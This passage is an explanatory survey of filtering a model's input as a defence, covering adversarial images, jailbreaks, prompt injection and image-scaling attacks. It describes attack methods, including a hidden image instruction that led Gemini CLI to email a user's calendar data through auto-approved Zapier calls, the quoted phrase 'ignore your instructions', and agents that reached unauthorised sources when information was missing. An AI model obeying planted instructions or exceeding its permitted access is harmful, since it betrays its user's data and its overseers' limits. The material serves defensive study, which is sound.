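# Deliberately Narrowing a Model's Perception as a Safety Strategy

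## What it means to narrow a model's perception

Narrowing a model's perception means placing a filter between an artificial intelligence (AI) model and the world so that the model receives less information. Engineers add such filters for several reasons, including cost, but a filter can also be a safety measure. If an attacker hides something harmful in one part of a picture or web page, a model that never receives that part cannot act on it. Filters range from a slight blur over a photograph to proposals for boxing, which means confining an advanced AI system by restricting what passes between it and the world.

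Let x be the raw input, such as a photograph or an email, and let f be the model, which turns its input into a label, an answer or an action. Without a filter, the output is f(x). Narrowing adds a filter T before the model, so the output becomes f(T(x)). T may be a few lines of code that shrink an image, a rule that deletes text from strangers, or a second model that summarizes the input.

A filter discards information when it turns different inputs into the same result. For example, a filter that removes colour can make images of a red apple and a green apple identical, so a model that receives only the filtered images can't tell them apart. This is useful if an attacker created the difference between the inputs, because the model then responds as it would have without the attack, but it is harmful if the task depends on that difference, as sorting apples by colour does.

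### Four kinds of narrowing

A filter can keep the whole scene but remove detail. OpenAI lets developers set the "detail" of images they send to its models. At the "low" setting, its GPT-6 Astra model receives an image scaled down to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. A street is still recognisable at that size, but the phone number on a shop sign may become unreadable. OpenAI recommends the original size for reading text, finding small objects and operating a computer from screenshots.

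A filter can also remove a whole kind of input. For example, a landlord's e-mail assistant might receive the text of each message but none of the pictures. Nobody can then attack the assistant through a picture, but it also cannot see a tenant's photograph of a broken boiler.

The filter can also restrict sources without changing the level of detail or the kinds of input. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* describes a list of allowed domains, which limits search results to those websites. A travel assistant with such a list might read an airline's own pages but never open a review site.

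Finally, a developer can give the model fewer tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. A household assistant might have only the calendar.

Taking away a model's tools can narrow its perception as well as its actions, because a tool is also an input channel. In Anthropic's account of web search, its model, Claude, issues a search, and Anthropic's servers run it and pass the results back. In the basic version, every result enters the context window, the body of text from which the model works, before Claude writes its answer. Anthropic bills search results as input tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes) and bills them again in later turns of the conversation. Its sample response to a question about the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon lists 6,039 input tokens, far more than the question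 contains.

Whoever writes the material at the other end of a tool therefore writes part of the model's input. When an agent (an AI system that takes actions towards a goal someone has set) operates a web browser, Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible route for malicious instructions. In newer versions of the search tool, Claude writes and runs code to filter the results before they reach the context window. This filter is a T in the full sense, although Anthropic presents it as a way to save tokens, and it selects for relevance rather than trustworthiness.

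### Three attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that small changes chosen to do the most damage make neural networks give wrong answers with high confidence. In the standard illustration, an attacker adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into named categories) labels it a gibbon. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the change mathematically as a very small distance between the original and altered inputs. The change doesn't have to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) stresses that the defining feature is that the attacker designed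 the input to cause a mistake. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a glossary and taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention stop signs that a vision system mistakes for speed-limit signs.

The attack is more than a decade old and still works on commercial systems. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, computed their alterations on freely available image models and sent the altered pictures to products such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get sexual content past a filter, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models. In one example, a shopper asks which of three watches to buy, and the altered photograph leads the model to recommend the attacker's watch. Zhang and colleagues point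 out that the model breaks no rule here. It answers accurately about what it perceives, but it misperceives the picture, so training it to refuse harmful requests does not help, and any defence has to act on perception.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) includes a jailbreak that asks for instructions on making "disruptive materials", presented as a document inside a spy thriller.

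In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content the model reads. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced this as indirect prompt injection. "Indirect" distinguishes it from the case where the user types the malicious instruction, but in work on agents the plain term usually means the indirect kind. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) lists three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source the agent consults. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for agents, includes everyday cases. In one, a user asks a banking assistant to pay a bill stored in a text file, while an attacker plants text in the data the assistant's tools return, telling the assistant to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

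Indirect prompt injection works because the model receives developers' instructions and outside data as one stretch of natural language. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), many applications have no reliable way to keep the two separate.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish the two text attacks by attacker and target. In a jailbreak the user works against the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user. This matters for narrowing because a system needs its user's message to serve the user, but it can often do without some of what outsiders have written.

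### Judging a defence

Every result about a filter depends on how hard the attacker tried to defeat it. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence. In the notation above, an ordinary attacker looks for an input that defeats f, while an adaptive attacker looks for one that defeats f and T together. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes both kinds of attacker. Its non-adaptive attacker uses one fixed pop-up and landing page for each attack, without knowing the defence. Its adaptive attacker may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, revising the attack based on each response.

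A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks can still fail against attacks adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Two defences that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt held the success rate of a fixed set of attacks to as little as 1%, but an adaptive search raised it above 95%. Nasr and colleagues borrow their standard from cryptography, where analysts have long assumed that the attacker knows how the system works.

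The percentages here are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that reach the attacker's goal. They mean little without the number of attempts and the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The Decoder reports a much lower rate for a later model, Claude Opus 5, of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. That figure and the 78.6% come from different tests with different numbers of attempts, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

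A model that receives no input is completely safe from malicious inputs but useless, so evaluations also need to measure utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks a system completes or its score on ordinary benchmarks. Debenedetti and colleagues measure utility both without an attack (benign utility) and during one (utility under attack), because an attacker who only disrupts the user's task has still done harm.

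*CT0* (2026), a paper on AI for cybersecurity, shows that the number of successful attacks can be misleading on its own. Without a guard, an agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks on it succeeded. One guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks. A fixed pattern-matching rule stopped every attack, but under attack the agent finished only 18 of 64 user tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. The test used two fixed types of attack, so the figures are better evidence of how much the guards reduce task completion than of how well they stop attacks.

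### What a filter can do to information

Information theory sets a limit on what any filter can achieve. Let y be the correct answer to the task, for instance the name of the animal in a photograph. The data-processing inequality is

I(T(x); y) ≤ I(x; y)

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, a filter that works from x alone cannot add information about the task. At best it loses nothing. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove what follows for a choice between two categories: an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities, never makes fewer errors behind a filter than in front of it. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states the same result for computer vision, where it seems to recommend using the raw image and skipping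 the preparation.

Any gain from narrowing must therefore come from the filter removing either what the attacker uses or what the model handles badly.

The inequality helps defend against an attacker because it applies to the attacker's message as well as to the correct answer. No filter can increase the information about that message that reaches the model, and a good filter sharply reduces it. But this reduction doesn't guarantee safety, because a command to send money takes very little information to convey.

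The less obvious gain comes from the model's own weaknesses, which Turgeman and Tirer examine in detail. Their classifier separates two clouds of points by estimating the centre of each from training examples and assigning every new point to the nearer centre. The filter reduces the number of dimensions but keeps the distance between the two true centres unchanged, so it removes only scatter that carries no information about the category. An ideal classifier would ignore that scatter, but a classifier trained on a limited number of examples can't ignore it completely, because it makes the estimated centres less accurate. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, with equally many examples of each category, the filter lowers a close approximation of the classifier's error rate for any finite number of examples. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, reducing the dimensions from 2,000 to 1,000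 cut errors by roughly 5% to 6% in relative terms. The benefit shrinks towards zero as the training data grow.

They found the same pattern with real photographs. After adding random noise to a standard collection of small images, they compared a classifier trained on the noisy images with one trained on images that a separate network had cleaned. Cleaning reduced the errors, most of all with a moderate amount of training data. But random noise is less harmful than the worst noise an attacker could choose, so these experiments explain how a filter can help a model but don't test whether it will withstand an attack.

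Another line of theory reaches a similar conclusion by redefining information. Under the classic definition, an encrypted message about the enemy's plans contains them in full, even though a reader without the key learns nothing from it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) counts only the information that a reader with limited computing power can extract, and by that measure decryption does create information. The paper describes this as invalidating the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful and helpful account, in which processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. The measure can also be negative for a single input, and according to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), this indicates that the model would do better to ignore that input.

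### How a filter can fail

A filter may let an attack through. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the most widely deployed defences clean text at the level of words and tokens, so they miss text whose harm lies in its meaning. For example, a rule that deletes the phrase "ignore your instructions" would not remove a polite paragraph saying that company policy now requires a bank transfer.

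The attacker may also target the filter. The risk is clearest when T is a model, because T then receives all of the attacker's content, however little it passes on. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model to judge whether attacks in their tests had succeeded, because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

A filter can work as its designers intended and still remove information the task needs. An agent missing that information does not always stop and ask for it, as a person might. In experiments covering three agent frameworks and six models, *GapLeak* (2026) found that agents lacking information for a task turned to sources they were not authorised to use, and that manipulated websites then induced them to disclose what they had collected. Defences based on least privilege, the rule that each component gets only the access its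 task needs, reduced the leaks, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. The restrictions had limited what the agents were allowed to use, but the agents could still reach the more sensitive sources.

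## Blurring and rounding images to remove adversarial noise

Researchers tested narrowing early on with image classifiers. The noise in an adversarial example is usually faint and finely detailed, while the object in the image, such as a panda or stop sign, is large and plain. A filter that discards fine detail might remove the noise and leave the object. In 2017 two groups published promising results with such filters. Within a year other researchers had defeated both defenses, and their attacks are still a standard test for new filters.

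### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observed that digital images hold more detail than recognition requires. A standard colour image allows about 16 million colours per pixel, yet people easily recognise things in black-and-white photographs. Because attackers can exploit the extra detail, Xu and colleagues reduced it by rounding each pixel's brightness to fewer levels and by smoothing the image. Their most effective smoother was a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. Rounding works best against small changes to many pixels, while median smoothing works better against large changes to a few, because an isolated odd pixel is rarely the middle value in its window.

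"Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks" tested these filters on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labelled only 2% of the images altered by eleven attacks. Rounding each colour channel to 16 levels raised this to 45%, and median smoothing raised it to 77%. The filters also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.8% to 93.1% with rounding and to 89.3% with smoothing.

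Xu and colleagues combined several filters in a detector that runs the classifier on the original image and on several squeezed copies. Each run produces a list of probabilities, one for each category. For each copy, the detector adds up the differences between its list and the original list, which gives a score between 0 and 2. It rejects the image if the highest score passes a threshold. Faint noise tends to lose its effect in the squeezed copies, so a large disagreement suggests an attack. The detector caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, and wrongly rejected 4% to 8% of legitimate images. It did worst against one of the oldest and simplest attacks, the fast gradient sign method, catching only 21% of successful cases on CIFAR-10.

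None of those attackers knew about the squeezing. In a separate test on handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues used an adaptive attack designed to fool the model while keeping its predictions for the original and squeezed images close. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when it could change pixels without limit, but many of the resulting digits looked suspicious or unreadable. Its success rate was 1% when no pixel could change by more than 30% of the brightness range.

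In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) got past the detector without designing an attack around it. Many attack programs have a setting for how confident the classifier must be in its wrong answer, and the original tests had set it low. An attack that only just succeeds will fail once a filter weakens it, but a stronger attack can survive. Increasing the setting raised one leading attack's success rate from 0% to 87% on MNIST and from 32% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

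On MNIST, these stronger attacks changed some pixels by most of the brightness range, well beyond the 30% limit, so the two sets of results are compatible. The CIFAR-10 result is more damaging because a simpler attack beat the detector every time, and the largest change to any pixel averaged only about 7% of the range.

### What rounding does to a small change

An example shows why rounding helps and how an attacker can exploit it. Suppose a greyscale image with 256 brightness levels, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), is rounded to 8 levels. The method of Xu and colleagues divides each value by 255, multiplies by 7, rounds to the nearest whole number and scales the result back. The eight possible outputs are about 36 levels apart, and the thresholds between them lie near 18, 55, 91, 128, 164, 200 and 237.

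Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels. Raising a pixel from 30 to 38 has no effect, because both values round to 36. But raising a pixel from 50 to 58 crosses the threshold at 55, so its rounded value jumps from 36 to 73.

A change of 8 levels can cross a threshold only if the pixel starts within 8 levels of one. Each threshold therefore has a vulnerable zone 16 levels wide. If the pixels are evenly spread over the scale, the vulnerable share is

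7 × 16 / 255 ≈ 44%

The attacker's changes to the other 56% vanish. But each change that does cross a threshold grows from 8 levels to about 36.

Rounding erases small changes to some pixels and enlarges them in others, and these two effects can cancel out. If the attacker brightens every pixel by 8 levels, only the pixels just below a threshold cross it, which is 7 × 8 / 255, or about 22% of them. Each of those jumps by 255 / 7, or about 36 levels, so the average change across the image is still 8. Concentrating the change in fewer pixels disrupts a pattern designed for the unrounded image, but an attacker who knows the thresholds can target the pixels where a small change has a large effect.

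Xu and colleagues gave an extreme example of how rounding can help an attacker, using only two levels, black and white. The attacker sets every pixel to either 49% or 51% of full brightness. A person sees a plain grey rectangle, but the classifier receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose, because rounding turns the 49% pixels black and the 51% pixels white.

Rounding worked well on handwritten digits because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, far from the single threshold in the middle. Rounding to two levels raised accuracy against one strong attack from 0% to 100%, while accuracy on ordinary digits fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Photographs contain many intermediate shades, so rounding's success on digits was a poor guide to its performance on photographs.

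### Filters designed to be hard to attack

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana et al., 2017) tested five filters on ImageNet. The three simple ones were rounding to 8 levels per colour channel, JPEG compression, and averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variance minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and constructs the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting replaces every small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches taken from clean photographs, so the finished image contains no pixels from the attacker.

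When the attacker had access to the classifier but didn't know about the filter, the classifier correctly labeled 40% to 60% of attacked images after random cropping, and 30% to 40% after total variance minimization or quilting. The undefended classifier correctly labeled 76% of clean images, which was the practical upper limit for these defenses.

The filters worked much better after Guo and colleagues retrained the classifier on filtered images. Against noise computed for the original classifier, their best defence stopped about 90% of attacks. It stopped about 60% when the attacker had the retrained classifier but still didn't know about the filter. However, quilting lowered accuracy on clean images to about 70%.

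Guo and colleagues argued that their two rebuilding filters would also be hard for an informed attacker to beat. Most attacks on classifiers use a gradient, which measures how much the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats.

Rounding interrupts the gradient-based search for adversarial noise because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded image unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction. Quilting has the same effect because the patch chosen from a library changes in jumps. Randomness makes the search even harder, since the gradient calculated for one random version of the image may be wrong for the next.

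### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that these obstacles left adversarial examples in place and only stopped the usual search program from finding them. They introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that deprive an attacker of a useful gradient.

In their method for rounding, JPEG compression and similar filters, the attacker runs the image through the real filter and classifier at each step but calculates the gradient as if the filter had changed nothing. In the report's notation, the search uses the gradient of f at the point T(x) in place of the missing gradient of f(T(x)).

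This works because a useful filter must leave the image recognisable, so T(x) stays close to x. The substitute gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. In the rounding example, the attacker can learn that a lighter shade would help fool the model, even though one small step leaves the rounded pixel unchanged. Repeated steps may then move the pixel past a rounding threshold.

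Attackers need a second technique for random filters. They run the image through many random versions of the filter and average the gradients, which favours noise that works against most versions. Athalye and colleagues combined the two techniques to attack filters that are both random and discontinuous, such as quilting.

They examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had set. Four of the seven show how far the results fell:

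| Defence | Images | Accuracy against the original attacks | Accuracy against the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest filters of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to make the input more typical | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

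Against the filters of Guo and colleagues, the attack could also choose which wrong label the classifier gave, and it succeeded every time.

The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were forms of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to label adversarial examples correctly instead of filtering its input. The stronger version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues describe two cases in which a filter was added to adversarial training, and neither filter helped. PixelDefend gave no extra robustness, and a model trained with thermometer encoding scored 30%, worse than one trained without it.

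### Fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that attackers often exploit patterns that people can't see but that help a classifier with ordinary images. This challenged Xu and colleagues' assumption that squeezing removes detail the classifier doesn't need.

They define a feature as any function g that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose there are two categories and the correct label y is either +1 or −1. A feature is useful if y · g(x) is above zero on average, because the sign of g(x) then tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A fragile feature is useful but not robust.

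Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information by training a classifier on them almost alone. For each training image, they picked a different category at random, added faint noise until a standard classifier assigned the image to that category, and relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. The only reliable connection between the images and their labels was in patterns too faint to see.

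A classifier trained on this collection reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every image from one category received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer, yet the classifier still reached 43.7%. The noise must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of cats, dogs and trucks.

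A filter strong enough to remove such patterns also removes evidence the classifier could have used, which is one reason to expect lower accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the task. Ilyas and colleagues describe a case in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because the robust features alone are sufficient.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" provides some support for narrowing. In one of its experiments, training images were rebuilt to keep mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model, and ordinary training on those images produced a much more robust classifier. But rebuilding the images required a model that was already robust. Blurring and rounding discard detail by a fixed rule, so they cannot distinguish fragile features from robust ones.

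### Excessive insensitivity

A classifier can also respond too little to changes in its input. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines images in which a small change alters the correct label but not the classifier's output. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and an overly insensitive classifier still labels it a 3.

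Suppose the smallest change needed to turn a particular 3 into a 5 has size s. A classifier that gives the same answer for all changes up to size s must get that 5 wrong. If developers make it insensitive only to smaller changes, an attacker may be able to fool it with a larger change that still leaves a recognisable 3. Avoiding both errors would require a distance measure that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the recognition task.

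Tramèr and colleagues tested this on a classifier with a certified defence, meaning a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the output. For 87% of MNIST test digits, the proof guaranteed that the classifier would give the original correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 40% of the brightness range. They then altered images within that limit to change which digit people saw. The classifier's label matched people's on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed the original label even for images that now showed a different digit.

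These experiments concern trained classifiers and handwritten digits, but a filter can cause the same error. Rounding every pixel to black or white, for instance, deletes any pen stroke lighter than mid-grey, so an 8 that differs from a 3 only by a faint stroke reaches the classifier as a 3.

### The multi-resolution defence

The idea returned in 2024 in a more elaborate form. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, took inspiration from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. Their defence makes four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It enlarges the copies to the original size and gives them all to the classifier at once. (Shrinking an image can also create an opening for attackers, who can hide a second picture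 that appears only at the smaller size.)

The defence also collects predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because these layers often still predict "dog" after an attack has made the final layer predict "car". A rule named CrossMax combines the predictions so that one very confident layer can't decide the result alone. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 levels. These scores matched or exceeded those of leading adversarially trained models.

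An independent team soon reported that an adaptive attack reduced accuracy almost to zero, but that result contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and applied the 8-level limit to each round separately instead of to the total change. The total change could therefore reach 160 levels, enough to obscure the original image.

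The team acknowledged the mistake and published a corrected evaluation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that proper attacks still reduced accuracy from 62% (for the publicly available version of the defence) to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. They used known techniques. Because CrossMax was obscuring the gradient, they replaced it with a plain average, found adversarial examples for that simpler model and used them against the original. They also averaged over the random changes, as Athalye and colleagues had done.

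Fort maintains that the remaining robustness is meaningful. In a preliminary test of a stronger version, he measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, though this is still less than half of the accuracy first reported. He also questions whether every successful attack should count as one. In two cases, the altered images changed the classifier's answer from house to road and from sea to mountain, and a lecture audience choosing from a short list of categories agreed with the classifier. As Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, the permitted change may be large enough to alter what the picture shows. But two images and an informal poll can't show how often this happens, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked meaningful.

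### Filters for vision-language models

Interest in filters has revived with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) gives the practical reason that adversarial training for these models needs large amounts of data and computing power, and its benefits often don't fully carry over. A filter can be added without retraining the model. The overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes methods that clean either the image or the numerical features the model extracts from it.

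Simple rounding barely reduced the success of attacks on eight vision-language models in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. The average success rate was 43.25% without a defence and 41.95% with rounding. Diffusion purification was the most effective of the four filters tested, reducing the average to 25.83%. It adds random noise to drown out the attacker's pattern, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and restore a plausible picture.

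The choice of filter also matters. In tests on the model Qwen-VL, *Seeing No Evil* (2026) found that JPEG compression and blur kept the success rate of its image attack low, while mild random noise left it fairly high.

Purification needs adaptive testing, just as the older filters did. PixelDefend also used a generative model to clean images, and its accuracy fell to 9% when the attacker took the cleaning into account. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) includes an adaptive attack in its evaluation, which covers captioning images, answering questions about them and classifying them. Its filter depends on a threshold chosen using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. The detector of Xu and colleagues needed only legitimate images to set its threshold, which required fewer assumptions about what an attack would look like.

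New filters continue to appear, including *SmoothShift* (2026), which aims to disrupt attacks while the model is in use. *VALD* (2026) is similar to feature squeezing. To save computing time, a quick first stage passes most clean images. For suspicious images, the system compares the model's responses to several transformed versions, keeps what is consistent and gives less weight to the rest. *VALD* reports strong accuracy but also notes that the comparison can confirm an error if it appears in every version. An attacker who averages over many transformations, as Athalye and colleagues did, is searching for that kind of error.

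## Shrinking images, and the attack that shrinking makes possible

Many AI products shrink large images before a model receives them. The main purpose, as Zeeshan and Satti note in *Chameleon* (2025), is to save computing power. Shrinking might weaken attacks because it discards detail, as blurring and rounding do, but it can also deliver them. The security firm Trail of Bits showed this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, using images that looked harmless at full size but displayed written instructions once a product had shrunk them.

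The main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program for its Gemini models. Trail of Bits had connected it to Zapier, a service that lets software act in a user's other accounts. The user uploads an ordinary-looking picture. Gemini CLI shows no preview, so the user never sees the smaller version that the model receives. That version contains instructions, and the model follows them, using Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The default Zapier setup approves every tool call automatically, so the user gets no chance to object.

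The hidden text also worked in Vertex AI Studio (Google's workspace for developers), Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture, not the shrunken one.

AllMind AI, a market-news service, reports that Google saw a risk only for users who manually disable safeguards, and no vulnerability in its default configuration. But Trail of Bits describes automatic approval as the default for the Zapier connection. Both accounts can be right if Google meant the defaults of Gemini CLI on its own.

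### How a person and a model come to see different pictures

The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep some pixels and drop the rest, a method called nearest-neighbour scaling. To reduce an image from 2,048 to 512 pixels on each side, a product can divide it into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and keep one pixel from each block. About 262,000 of the original 4.2 million pixels therefore determine the whole result. An attacker who sets those pixels controls the entire image the model receives, while a person looking at the original sees mostly the pixels that scaling discards.

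Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, introduced this attack against image classifiers. One of their pictures looked like a sheep to people but became a wolf when the classifier's software shrank it. Baidu's commercial service labelled a similar picture "Grey Wolf" with 94% confidence. The attack also fooled services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. The companies did not disclose how they shrank images, but only a few methods are in common use, so Xiao and colleagues could find the right one by trial and error.

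In these cases, the classifier receives a picture of a wolf and correctly labels it a wolf. The person sees the original image, x, but the model receives T(x), the output of the filter T. An ordinary adversarial example exploits a weakness in the model, f, whereas this attack exploits a weakness entirely in the filter. Making the classifier more robust would therefore not help, as Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing*.

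Quiring and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig, worked out which shrinking methods are vulnerable. Let β be the number of times smaller each side becomes, and let σ be the width, in original pixels, of the area that the method consults for each new pixel. For a square image, the share r of original pixels that affect the result is limited by

r ≤ (σ / β)²

Nearest-neighbour scaling has a width of 1, so in a fourfold reduction the attacker has to alter only 1/16 of the pixels. Bilinear scaling takes a weighted average of nearby pixels, and its width is 2 in two of the three software libraries that Quiring and colleagues examined. This raises the share to 1/4, and in their example the hidden picture, a cat, starts to show in the full-size image. With a width of 4, the attacker would have to alter every pixel, and the attack fails. But an attacker can often choose the size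 of the original. Doubling its height and width makes the reduction eightfold, and the bilinear share falls back to 1/16.

Averaging hinders the attack more when the averaged area grows with the reduction factor. Area scaling gives all 16 pixels in a block equal weight, so changing one from black to white raises the average by only 255/16, or about 16 brightness levels out of 255. To turn a dark block light, the attacker must change most of its pixels, and a person can see that change.

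A study with 36 participants supported this analysis. When the reduction was more than fivefold, most participants missed the hidden picture in images made for the two libraries with fixed widths. The third library, Pillow, widens the area automatically, and participants always noticed the hidden picture in images made for its bilinear and bicubic methods.

Some kinds of averaging don't prevent the attack. Trail of Bits explains that bicubic scaling combines 16 neighbouring pixels but gives some much more weight than others. An attacker can mainly change the heavily weighted pixels in dark parts of the picture, where people are less likely to notice.

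Quiring and colleagues also built a repair that works with any shrinking method. Before the image shrinks, the repair finds the pixels that the method will use and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method will also use. An attacker would have to alter about half of the remaining neighbours to control the median. Even attackers who knew about the repair could not defeat it without leaving obvious marks. The repair has been much more successful than the filters against adversarial noise. Quiring and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a shrinking method, unlike a trained model, is a short, fixed calculation that researchers can analyse completely.

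In a later paper, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected attacks that replace the whole picture, including attacks by an adaptive adversary.

### What the proposed remedies leave open

Trail of Bits recommends that products stop shrinking images and limit the size of uploads instead. The model then receives the same picture the user uploaded, which removes this mismatch. But users still have to shrink large photographs before uploading them, and if their software uses a vulnerable method, the hidden text may appear at that stage.

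A size limit also does not stop attacks that hide instructions in ways people find hard to see at full size, since these attacks don't need the product to shrink the image. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) wrote faint text into images by changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. With the best settings, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 37.6% of the time, and stronger changes raised this to 76.6%. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and Zhang (2026) matched the lettering to the background of ordinary photographs and succeeded up to 64% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo.

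The second recommendation is to show users exactly what the model receives, even in command-line tools. Anyone who looked at such a preview would have seen the instructions in the calendar attack. A preview helps less with faint text, and not at all when an agent collects images from web pages while its user is doing something else.

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be designing systems so that text inside an image cannot trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. This limits the damage from any prompt injection, however it reached the model. But a hidden instruction could still distort an answer, for example by making a contract summary omit a penalty clause, because writing a summary needs no approval. Approval also depends on users reading the requests, and a user who sees dozens a day may stop reading them.

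Trail of Bits advises against simply switching to the least vulnerable shrinking method, whereas Quiring and colleagues considered area scaling a reasonable defence. Zeeshan and Satti's results offer some support for Trail of Bits' advice. Their program, which repeatedly adjusts an image according to Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses, succeeded 86% to 92% of the time across three shrinking methods. But they used only 20 images and one model. They also report no comparison with full-size images, so some of the successes may be ordinary adversarial examples that would have worked without shrinking.

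### Hidden text that averaging reveals

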